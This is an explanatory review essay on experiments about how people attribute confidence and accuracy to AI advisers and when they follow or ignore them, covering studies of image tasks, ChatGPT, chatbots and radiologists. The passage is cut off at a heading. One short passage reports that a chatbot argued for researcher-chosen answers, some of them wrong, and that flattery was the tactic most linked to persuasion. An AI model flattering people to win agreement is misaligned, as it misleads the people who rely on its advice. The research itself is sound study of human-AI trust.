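The confidence people attribute to an AI is different from how reliable they believe it is, because a person can think an adviser is sure of an answer and still think the answer is wrong. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied attributed confidence in seven preregistered experiments with 506 participants in total. They published the results in *Communications Psychology* in April 2026 but had designed most of the experiments by spring 2023.

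In the first experiment, participants looked at pairs of grainy images and decided which one contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers adjusted the contrast until each participant was right about 60 to 75 percent of the time. Participants then watched 88 choices by "another person" and 88 by a "robot", and rated from 0 to 100 how confident the chooser had been each time. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, from the accuracy and response times of earlier human participants, so any consistent difference in the ratings came from what participants believed about people and robots.

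| What participants watched | Participants | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, with human-like timing | 113 | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a pattern, with machine-like timing | 109 | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a pattern, with the AI called a "computer algorithm" | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 59 | 63 | 59 |
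| Naming the emotion on a face | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The gap was between 9 and 12 points in the pattern task, whether the researchers showed a picture of a robot or only mentioned an algorithm. It was 4 points in the task about country populations. In the first experiment, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as participants watched more choices.

The ratings do not show that people thought the AI was more confident than it was, although Colombatto and Fleming call this an illusion of confidence in AI. In the second and third experiments, the researchers gave both the AI and the person confidence scores based on the accuracy of a neural network, which was right roughly 60 to 75 percent of the time. Participants' average ratings of the AI, 64 and 57, were within that range or just below it. Their average ratings of the person, 52 and 48, were further below. By this standard, participants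 underrated the person more than they overrated the AI.

At the end, participants also rated how well each chooser had done, which is closer to believed reliability. In each of the first five experiments, they rated the AI higher than the person, although it was no more accurate. The average difference between the two ratings was 0.50 to 0.83 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants. Here too, participants may have overrated the AI, underrated the person, or both. Four of these experiments also measured attributed confidence, and its correlation with these ratings was only 0.26 to 0.44, so participants did not treat confidence and performance as the same thing.

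Press coverage has blurred the distinction. HotHardware's news article about the research, *The Confidence Trap*, has the subtitle "Why People Overestimate the Accuracy of Smooth-Talking AI". But the experiments mainly measured confidence, and the AI only picked an image, a country or an emotion, without talking.

Even someone who reads an AI's confidence correctly may misjudge its accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. People who relied on the models' confidence would overestimate their accuracy overall but underestimate it on the easiest tasks.

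In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, ratings of confidence depended strongly on how quickly the person or robot made a choice. Each extra second lowered the average rating by about 9 points for the person and 11 for the robot. Hesitation is a reasonable sign of doubt in people, but a computer's response time need not reflect doubt. Colombatto and Fleming therefore list decision speed among the cues likely to mislead people about AI. They did not test whether speed also changed estimates of how often the AI was right.

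The emotion task showed no overall gap, but ratings depended on whether participants watched the AI or the person first. Those who watched the AI first rated the person about 4 points higher, while those who watched the person first rated the AI almost 4 points higher. Participants said afterwards that some of the human choices had surprised them, so seeing a person's odd answers may have improved their opinion of the algorithm that came next. The evidence for a weaker effect in emotion judgments also comes from comparing separate experiments, some of which found a significant difference and one of which did not. A single experiment with both kinds of task would be a better test.

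Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people think AI is confident because they expect it to be accurate. To test this, they had 57 participants watch two algorithms make 44 choices each, with feedback after every choice. One algorithm was right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. Participants then rated how confident the algorithms were in new choices. They got no feedback on these choices, and both algorithms were now right about 65 percent of the time. Participants gave the algorithm with the better record an average confidence rating of 59, and the other 55.

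The experiment shows that beliefs about accuracy can raise attributed confidence, but they may not explain the whole gap between AI and people. A 25-point difference in past accuracy changed attributed confidence by less than 4 points, whereas describing the chooser as an AI rather than a person changed it by 9 to 12 points in the same pattern task. Participants may have arrived with very high expectations of AI that 44 choices could not match. Or they may think of machines as decisive for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

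### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

What people expect of an AI also depends on how hard the task looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect an AI to struggle with whatever people find difficult, a tendency they call human projection. In their model, people judge a problem's difficulty for the AI by mixing its difficulty for humans with its true difficulty for the AI:

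perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

Here *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Suppose we measure difficulty by failure rate, and people fail a problem 80 percent of the time while the AI fails it 20 percent of the time. Someone with a *λ* of 0.5 would expect the AI to fail it 50 percent of the time. With a *λ* of 0 they would correctly expect 20 percent, and with a *λ* of 1 they would expect 80 percent, the same as for a person.

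Projection also affects what people learn from watching an AI succeed or fail. For example, someone unsure whether an AI is strong or weak might expect a strong one to solve 95 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, and a weak one to solve 80 percent and 20 percent. A failure on an easy problem is then four times as likely from a weak AI as from a strong one (20 percent against 5), but a failure on a hard problem is only twice as likely (80 percent against 40). Success on a hard problem is three times as likely from a strong AI, while success on an easy one is only slightly more likely. This reasoning is sensible for judging a student, but it misleads people when the problems an AI tends to fail differ from the ones people find hard.

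Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory on 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths and science test for schools. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, solved 82 percent of them, while adults recruited online solved 67 percent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people. In the main experiment, 911 participants tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They were paid small amounts for accurate estimates.

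Participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 80 percent, which was almost exactly right. However, they overestimated its accuracy on the easiest problems (about 90 percent) and underestimated it on the hardest (65 percent), when the true figure was around 80 percent for both. Whether a study finds overestimation can therefore depend on how difficult its problems are.

This helps explain the results from Steyvers and colleagues, who deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models. People cannot easily tell which questions those are. If they judge by what people find hard, they will overestimate the AI on questions that are hard only for the AI and underestimate it on questions that are hard only for people.

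It was understandable that participants considered how hard the problems were for humans, since they couldn't know in advance that this was unrelated to ChatGPT's errors, and another AI might well do worse on harder problems. But the same habit makes people underestimate models more as the models improve. If a model solved nearly all the hardest problems and people still gave it a 65 percent chance of solving each one, their estimates would be more than 30 points too low.

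In the next part of the experiment, about 800 participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on a new problem, then revised their estimate for a different, hard one. As the theory predicts, they raised their estimates more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux's regression estimates imply that revisions differed between typical easy and typical hard problems by about 13 points after a success and 5 points after a failure.

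People may also be harsher on mistakes that no person would make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this in a field experiment with 905 parents and expectant parents, using real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and parenting. All the conversations contained useless answers, but one group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make and the other saw stranger ones. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where in the car to install it would be useless but still about car seats. An answer about the best brand of baby food would be just as useless and much odder. Before the experiment, the researchers had parents rate the answers to make sure both sets were equally unhelpful.

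Estimates of Dewey's performance fell 80 percent more among participants who saw the odder mistakes, and trust fell 75 percent more. Afterwards, 39 percent of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Only 1.3 percent of the first group (roughly 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (roughly 15) went on to use Dewey, so the effect on later use is much less certain than the effect on opinions.

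Raters found a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people reject a good chatbot because its mistakes look unreasonable. Projection could lead people to underestimate AI in this way, but the difference between the groups shows only that strange mistakes damage people's opinions more than human-like ones. Researchers would have to compare each group's estimates with Dewey's actual accuracy to show which group was closer.

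### From judging an AI to using it

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also gave their own answer after judging the model's, and 82 percent of the time they chose the same one. Depending on the topic, the median participant expected to get only 30 to 45 percent of similar questions right, and participants overestimated models that got about half right. Like Ben, they seem to have thought that the AI was more accurate than they were, and followed it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Because these participants knew so little about the subjects, the experiments don't show whether experts who overestimate an AI would ignore it.

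In Colombatto and Fleming's fifth experiment, 52 participants did the pattern task with advice from an adviser about as accurate as they were. When the adviser disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 70 percent of the time. The odds that they would switch were about four times as high when they thought the advice came from an algorithm instead of a person. This is consistent with the other experiments, in which participants thought AI was more confident. However, these 52 participants did not rate the adviser's confidence, so we cannot tell whether those who thought the algorithm was more confident were the ones who followed it.

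Dreyfuss and Raux connected beliefs to decisions more directly. They gave 117 participants 60 maths problems to hand to either an AI or a randomly chosen person, and showed them after each problem whether the one they chose had solved it. The AI solved 66 percent of both the easier and the harder problems, while people solved 78 percent of the easier ones and 23 percent of the harder ones. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI would produce the most correct answers, an average of 14.4, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything and 10.1 if people did.

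Projection makes the best plan hard to find. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems will assume it also beats them on easy ones. Someone who never uses the AI doesn't see it succeed, so they can keep underestimating it indefinitely. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less if the AI seemed less human. When they called it Morgan and gave it a human-like logo, 34 percent of participants used it for everything, compared with 15 percent when they presented it as a "black box". Participants chose the best plan 55 percent of the time with Morgan and 73 percent with the black box.

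The evidence for better decisions is weaker than these figures suggest. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best plan. The researchers thought participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they recruited the second sample and labelled the problems by school level.

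Opinions formed on one task may also affect decisions on another. Erlei and Gadiraju studied this with 240 participants who could delegate grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images to one simulated AI whose accuracy was different on each task.

People who estimate an AI's accuracy as spectators do not experience much of what happens when a person has to decide. They can believe that a program gets 85 scans in 100 right without having to give up a reading of their own. Ana reads the scan first and may think less of the program once it disagrees with her, but an experiment with spectators cannot show whether she would.

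## Experiments that measure belief and use in the same people

To find out how common people like Ana are, researchers have to compare the beliefs of people who followed an AI's advice with those of people who didn't. Suppose 100 people work with an AI that is right 70 percent of the time. On average they believe it is right 80 percent of the time, and 40 of them ignore it. The average doesn't show whether those 40 overestimate the AI, because beliefs could be spread across the group in several ways.

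| Difference in belief between the two groups | Average belief of the 60 who follow | Average belief of the 40 who ignore it | Average belief of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Small | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Large | 90% | 65% | 80% |

If the difference is large, people who ignore the AI underestimate its reliability on average, and the overall overestimate comes entirely from those who follow it. If the difference is small or absent, both groups overestimate its reliability. When an experiment reports only the average belief and the rate of use, its results are consistent with all three rows.

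### High expectations of a machine and a preference for oneself

The idea that people expect a machine to perform well and still rely on themselves goes back to research on automated aids for soldiers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and about half showed a camouflaged soldier. The students and a program called a contrast detector each judged whether a soldier was there.

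Before starting, some students estimated how many mistakes the program would make on the 200 slides. Others estimated this for an earlier participant whose answers they would see. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was not perfect. On average, students expected the program to make about 14 mistakes (93 percent accuracy) and the person to make about 46 (77 percent accuracy).

In the experiments on choice, students answered each slide before seeing the program's answer. After the last slide, the researchers told some of them how many mistakes they and the program had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the program's would determine their reward, a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Among those who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own answers. In a related experiment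 by Moes and others, 67 percent chose their own answers after learning that the program had made half as many mistakes as they had.

The 93 percent accuracy estimate and the figure for refusing to use the program may come from different students, because those who gave the estimates expected to see the program's answers before deciding, while those who made the choice saw them afterwards. The results therefore don't establish that students refused to use a program they thought was 93 percent accurate. The report also does not give an actual error rate alongside the expected one, so readers can't tell whether 93 percent was too high. Students who received feedback knew the program's record by the time they chose, so they no longer had to rely on their first guess about it.

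The choice is still hard to explain, because these students had been told that the program was better than they were, and anyone going by accuracy alone would have switched. Perhaps too little was at stake. A student who got 20 percent of the slides wrong could expect eight coupons from their own answers and nine from those of a program that got 10 percent wrong, a difference of 50 cents.

The students' written reasons suggest that they had several motives. In one experiment, 23 percent of participants wrote that they did not trust the program as much as they trusted themselves. In another, where feedback showed that the aid and the student had made about the same number of mistakes, 71 percent defended their choice by saying that the aid would not have earned them more. That would justify being indifferent, but it doesn't explain why they preferred themselves. Others thought it fairer to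 be paid for their own work. About 44 percent of those with a human aid gave this kind of reason, compared with 17 percent of those with the program.

In a journal article, the same group (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to underuse the automated aids. Worry about fairness is a poor explanation for this difference if people worry about it more when the aid is human, as they did in the earlier experiment.

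The researchers explain this by a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever make mistakes. This could make the same record look bad for a machine and good for a person. A student who expects 14 mistakes from the program and sees 20 is disappointed, while one who expects 46 from a person and sees 20 is impressed. If this is right, though, students may have thought less of the program than of the person by the time they chose. Their beliefs would then match their choices, and the two would seem to conflict only because the students were asked about their beliefs too early. Researchers could check by asking for the estimate again just before the choice.

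In other experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues found that feedback on the program's superior performance, given after each slide or at the end, reduced underuse. In their framework, people compare the machine with themselves, as Ana does, but a sense of control and a moral obligation to rely on oneself separately influence whether they use it.

### Whether people who think better of an AI use it more

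Experiments that measure both people's opinion of a machine and their use of it generally find that people use it more when they think better of it. In an early study by Lee and Moray, which Dzindolet and colleagues review, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, and could control each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. Their use of automation was related to how they rated its ability compared with their own. But they rarely changed who controlled a subsystem during a session, even after it failed.

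An experiment on lie detection had a similar result. According to a summary by Bhattacharya and colleagues, Von Schenk and others (2024) trained an algorithm on true and false written statements about people's weekend plans. It was right 67 percent of the time, but participants weren't told this. They could consult it for a small fee or for free. Only a minority did, and they almost always accepted its verdict. People's beliefs about how well it performed relative to the alternative influenced whether they consulted it. Most refusals therefore happened before anyone saw any advice, and a study that recorded only responses to advice would have missed them and found nearly complete acceptance.

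*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) also separated asking for advice from using it. In the first experiment, 200 people in the United States planned a staff retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own planning, in the AI's information and in working with the AI. They could then press a button to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. The most complete plan for each event earned $10.

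People who asked for advice had been more confident in the AI and less confident in themselves than people who did not ask. This is close to the comparison in the table above, and it rules out the row with no difference, at least for requests. It can't distinguish between the other two rows, because there is no true value to compare a 7-point rating with. The researchers also combined confidence in the AI's information with confidence in working with it, because the two were closely correlated (0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Someone who thought the AI knew a lot about camping but doubted that they could get anything useful out of it would therefore have a combined rating near the middle.

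Afterwards, the two groups' opinions moved further apart. Those who had asked for advice became more confident in the AI, and those who had declined became more confident in themselves. People whose plans more closely resembled the AI's text also gained confidence in both the AI and themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Using advice can therefore change what people believe about it. If researchers ask for beliefs only at the end, followers may think more highly of an AI than decliners do even if the two groups started with the same opinion.

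Confidence rose even though the researchers had removed a key step from each of GPT-4's plans. People who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote longer plans but often failed to notice that something important was missing.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked participants for something closer to how reliable they believed the AI was. A single AI helped with grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and each participant decided 30 times whether to accept its output or act alone. The researchers tracked participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy throughout and compared the changes in those beliefs with the changes implied by Bayes' rule.

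To make that comparison, the researchers treated a starting belief as if it came from a number of imagined earlier cases. Suppose someone starts out believing the AI is right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight cases right and two wrong. They then see ten real cases, of which it gets five right. Together that makes 13 right out of 20, so they should lower their estimate to 65 percent. Participants moved in the correct direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them at 72.5 percent. If the AI's accuracy on the task is really 50 percent, they overestimate it by 22.5 points instead of 15. Someone who started too low would also correct their underestimate too slowly.

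Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next, such as from grammar to trip planning. When their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. People can therefore overestimate an AI on a hard task after seeing it do well on an easy one, or underestimate it on an easy task after seeing it fail at a hard one. Before using the AI, people who were generally inclined to trust automation expected more of it, as did people who knew more about AI.

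Belief in the AI's accuracy was the main predictor of whether participants accepted its output. Biswas and colleagues used beliefs from before the decision, so the decision could not have influenced them. Their findings on self-confidence are less consistent. They report in the abstract that it independently reduced reliance among people with the same belief about the AI, but write in the introduction that it did not predict delegation once they accounted for those beliefs. This matters for Ana, who ignores the program only because of her high opinion of herself. If self-confidence has little effect, people like her should be rare, and an inflated opinion of an AI should usually lead people to use it.

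Even when belief and use are strongly related on average, people can reject advice from an AI that they overestimate. Suppose people accept an AI's output 80 percent of the time when they think it is 90 percent accurate, and 50 percent of the time when they think it is 75 percent accurate. Belief then predicts use very well. But if the AI is actually 65 percent accurate, all of these people overestimate it, and they still reject 20 to 50 percent of its output.

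### What happens when people learn the AI's accuracy

If an inflated belief leads people to use an AI, correcting it should make them use the AI less. In their experiment with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, Bhattacharya and colleagues told some participants, but not others, how accurate the AI was. The median participant expected the AI to get three of five right. The best AI matched that expectation, and the others did worse.

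Telling participants the AI's accuracy barely changed how much they used the best AI, which improved their results either way. With the AI that got two of five right, participants who didn't know its accuracy relied on it more and did slightly worse than they had on their own, though the drop was not statistically significant. With the weakest AI, which got one of five right, uninformed participants did significantly worse than on their own, while those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the drop.

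The researchers conclude that the difference between expected and actual accuracy entirely explains the excess reliance on the two weaker AIs. The comparison between informed and uninformed groups supports this conclusion, since both groups read the same transcripts. Comparisons between the best and the weakest AI are harder to interpret because the weakest AI also came with the hardest questions. The guesses came from GPT-4, which got 56 percent of 132 transcripts right. The researchers created the weakest AI by choosing four transcripts that GPT-4 had got wrong and one that it had got right, and people themselves did worse than chance on that set.

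In the same experiment, uninformed participants with the weakest AI switched to its guess on only 22 percent of transcripts. If their first guesses matched the AI's about a third of the time, as chance would produce with three contestants, they switched in about a third of disagreements. So people who typically thought the AI was right 60 percent of the time kept their own guess in most disagreements, and were usually better off for it. Because this compares whole groups, we can't tell whether the participants who kept their own guesses had lower expectations of the AI than those who switched.

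Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had to work out from experience how accurate a chatbot was. They answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The chatbot argued for an answer that the researchers had chosen. It established a track record in the first four conversations, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence it then had. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

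| The chatbot's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants responded strongly to the record only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two chatbots. Participants relied heavily on the chatbot in the early conversations. They relied on it less after seeing evidence of mistakes, but not more when it kept being right. This pattern would be expected if they started with a high opinion of chatbots and had little room to raise it.

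Other explanations are possible. People learn from feedback about their own accuracy as well as the chatbot's. Someone who rejects the chatbot's answer four times and turns out to be right each time has reason to trust their own judgment more. People also rated the chatbot only at the end, so their ratings could reflect how the conversations had gone and do not show what they believed when they decided. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was also the one the participant had been least confident about, which would have made even a mediocre adviser look worth following. A separate group of 90 students who tried the questions beforehand got 47 percent right and were 64 percent confident on average.

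A good record can mislead people even when they judge it correctly. In the first experiment, 40 participants with a feedback record of correct advice reached the final comparison. For 24 of them, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, and it still persuaded them far more often than chance. They had judged the earlier evidence correctly, because the chatbot had been right in every previous conversation.

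Even people who know that an AI is highly accurate may not follow it. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, had Londoners decide whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same man. Sixteen of the pairs showed two different men. Participants judged each pair alone and then again after seeing the output of a real face recognition system. The researchers told them that the system had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on earlier pairs, and it made no mistakes on these.

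None of the participants matched the system's perfect score, so each gave at least one final answer that contradicted a system that was always right. Nobody can overestimate an AI that is 100 percent accurate, so the participants gave its advice too little weight, doubted its stated accuracy, or both. Someone who believed the stated accuracy and weighed the advice properly would have had to be more than 99.9 percent sure of their own answer to reject the system's. If they underweighted the advice as heavily as Emil does, being about 89 percent sure would be enough.

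In one version of the experiment, 56 participants saw only the system's verdict of match or mismatch, and after the last pair they estimated their own accuracy and the system's. Asking afterwards avoids drawing attention to accuracy during the task, but by then people may have adjusted their opinion of the system to fit how often they overruled it. Participants also had only weak insight into how well they had done themselves.

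Mueller and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock with a similar outcome. Participants used a face recognition system that was right more than 90 percent of the time, and they knew its exact accuracy. Most did better with the system than without it, but on average they did far worse than the system would have done alone. They missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions.

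### Moving towards advice without accepting it

An experiment on guessing people's ages gives the most detailed picture of how beliefs move after each piece of advice, and complicates the claim that people simply underweight AI. In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people looked at 160 faces each and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The researchers paid them according to the accuracy of either their first or their revised answer, chosen at random, and ended up with 60,252 pairs of answers. (The abbreviation in the title stands for data-generating process, which here means whatever produces the AI's recommendations.)

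On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. The average is this low partly because it includes faces on which the participant already agreed with the AI and had little reason to move. Participants who were already fairly sure of the recommended answer did not move, on average. These were people who had put the chance that the person pictured was over 21 at about 62 percent or more before the AI said "Over 21", or at about 31 percent or less before it said "Under 21". The participants who moved most had been nearly certain of one answer before the AI recommended the other.

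Grether's rule, which the report used to explain Emil's behaviour, predicts that people move most when they are unsure, but participants did the opposite. Under the rule, with a likelihood ratio of 9 raised to the power 0.3, a person who starts at 50 percent moves to about 66 percent, while a person who starts at 5 percent moves only to about 9 percent.

Kovach and colleagues therefore compared Grether's rule with two others. Under the first, people move a fixed share of the way towards a belief that fits the recommendation. Suppose that belief is 70 percent for "Over 21" and the share is 30 percent. A person who starts at 5 percent then moves to 24.5, nearly 20 points, while a person who starts at 50 moves to 56, a change of 6 points. Under the second, people keep their belief if it already agrees with the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards the nearest belief that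 does. Both rules predicted new answers better than the version of Grether's rule favoured in the radiologist study.

The person who moves from 5 to 24.5 percent would still say that the face belongs to someone under 21. A study that recorded only final choices would count that person as having ignored the AI, although they had moved further than anyone else. Some apparent refusals in experiments with yes-or-no answers may be shifts of this kind. This large shift by a confident person also seems at odds with the finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that confident people were less likely to change their answers. Both results could be true if fewer confident people move but those who do move a long way, a pattern that averages would hide.

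When the researchers split the data by participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy, the same three regularities appeared in each part: hardly any movement after agreement, large movements after strong disagreement, and small ones in between. They appeared both among people who knew nothing about the AI and among people who had been told its overall accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. Beliefs could still affect the size of the movements, but the way people combined the AI's answer with their own doesn't seem to come from ignorance of how good the AI was.

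An average movement of 7 points also doesn't show that participants underestimated the AI, because people can overrate an AI, as Emil does, and still move too little.

### Using advice more than one's opinion of it would warrant

Belief and use can also diverge in the other direction, when people follow advice they have little reason to trust. In the always-wrong group of Jones and colleagues, the chatbot still persuaded 21 percent of participants with feedback after they had seen it argue for four wrong answers in a row. These participants may not have thought it reliable, since people can judge an argument on its merits whatever they think of its source. Consistent with this, conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement that the chatbot recommended an answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

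The timing of advice may also matter. In another experiment with the slides of camouflaged soldiers, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the program's verdict before they gave their own. Different groups were told that the program was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Students made mistakes 27 percent of the time when the program was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. The researchers found the same tendency at all three levels of accuracy, which suggests that students told "60 percent" were no more careful than those told "90 percent".

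They concluded that seeing the advice first produces too much reliance and seeing it afterwards too little. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the two results come from separate experiments that also measured reliance differently. One counted mistakes on each slide, and the other used a single choice made at the end. If the program tended to fail on the slides where the soldier was hardest to see, students would also have made more mistakes on those slides without any advice. A group that never saw the program's answers would show how much of the difference came from the program.

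*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) includes such a group. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In most of the experiments, participants decided for themselves whether to ask the AI. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

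Participants in that experiment declined to answer 35 percent of the time without the AI and 1 percent of the time with its answer on the screen. When correct answers earned 10 cents and wrong ones cost 10 cents, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. The effect was about as large as in the previous experiment, where advice appeared only on request and the rate without payment fell from 32 to 2 percent. But participants in the previous experiment had asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, so few of them would have preferred to do without it. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how unrequested advice affects someone who distrusts AI.

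An earlier experiment in the series, with 812 people and advice on request, also measured confidence. When people were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without access to the AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers was 28 percent without access and 10 percent with it. These ratings measure how sure people were of their answers, not how reliable they thought the AI was. Someone who vaguely remembers a red uniform and sees the AI answer "red" may become quite sure without having any view on how often the AI is right about films. High confidence in an answer copied from the AI does imply a belief that the AI was right in that case, but some people may have kept their own answers, and the averages do not separate the two groups.

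Even for those who believed the AI, the mistake came partly from how the researchers selected the questions. They tried some of the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect help with a film question, and had no way to know that this AI would fail on nearly all of them.

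Marcoccia and colleagues found that participants who were paid for correct answers asked the AI less often, 4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. They also got more answers right when they had the AI. If participants had been convinced that the AI knew better than they did, the money would have given them more reason to ask it. Some of them probably had doubts about the AI that they did not act on when no money was at stake, though payment may also have made them try harder to remember the film.

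## Professionals at work and surveys of the public

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers, and a wrong answer cost them a few cents or nothing. Professionals have more training and more at stake. They also overrule AI for reasons that rarely arise in an experiment, such as a shortage of staff or something a caller said.

### Radiologists given an AI's predictions

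In the experiment that found radiologists giving little weight to AI, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each of several conditions. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists was above 50 percent.

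Judged against the specialists' verdicts, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they saw its predictions, the gap between its probabilities and theirs shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their probabilities about 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdicts.

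Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was intermediate. Suppose a radiologist gives a condition a 5 percent chance and the AI gives it 40 percent. If the condition occurs in fewer than 40 percent of cases, the prediction looks like evidence for it, and the radiologist raises the estimate. But the AI's figure may come from a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed. Treating the prediction as new evidence is then dependence neglect, which can make a radiologist's judgments worse in a way that underweighting the AI alone cannot.

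In the August 2026 version of the paper, the radiologists' estimated weights are 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own information. These estimates assume that the probability a radiologist states without the AI correctly reflects the radiologist's own evidence, but stated probabilities can be too extreme or too cautious. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues replace the stated probabilities with estimates of how often the condition was present when radiologists stated a given probability. The weights then become 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologists' own information.

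With the first pair of weights, Emil rejects the program's answer, but with the corrected pair, he gives it a 65 percent chance and accepts it. Agarwal and colleagues think their findings hold after the correction, since the same model fits best and the AI still gets less than full weight. However, the claim that radiologists favour their own information over the AI's depends on the gap between the two weights, and the correction almost eliminates that gap.

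### What the radiologists believed

Agarwal and colleagues measured the radiologists' opinions of the AI's accuracy only roughly. Before the experiment, participants saw charts of its accuracy, a summary of how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. In a survey at the end, 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate and 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. Of the 104 people who commented on the tool, 57 described it as helpful, based on a language model's sorting of the comments.

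Few radiologists therefore had a low opinion of the AI, even though they typically gave it little weight. The weights estimated for each radiologist separately centred close to the group's 0.26. Many of them may have thought the AI was accurate and still made little use of it, although the corrected weights make this less certain. Like a trust scale, the survey cannot show that they overestimated the AI, because a radiologist who calls it accurate has not said how often it is right.

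The same experiment gives better information about how far radiologists trusted themselves. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, compared each radiologist's average confidence without the AI with the share of their judgments that matched the specialists'. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the AI. A gap smaller by one standard deviation went with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points. That is as large as the average gain, from 90.1 to 90.6 percent. (Martin's analysis covers 15 findings on each X-ray, while the main results of Agarwal and colleagues cover two.)

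This is some support for the idea that people like Ana miss out on good advice because they misjudge themselves. But Martin's main measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and Ana's problem is overconfidence. Overconfident radiologists gained less from the AI, but that result was not statistically significant. The main result also narrowly missed significance when Martin weighted every radiologist equally, and he describes it as an association that does not show what would happen if someone's confidence changed. In an experiment on guessing ages, Kovach and colleagues likewise estimate that people give an AI less weight when they are more confident in their own answers, and more weight when they believe the AI is more accurate.

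### Dividing the scans

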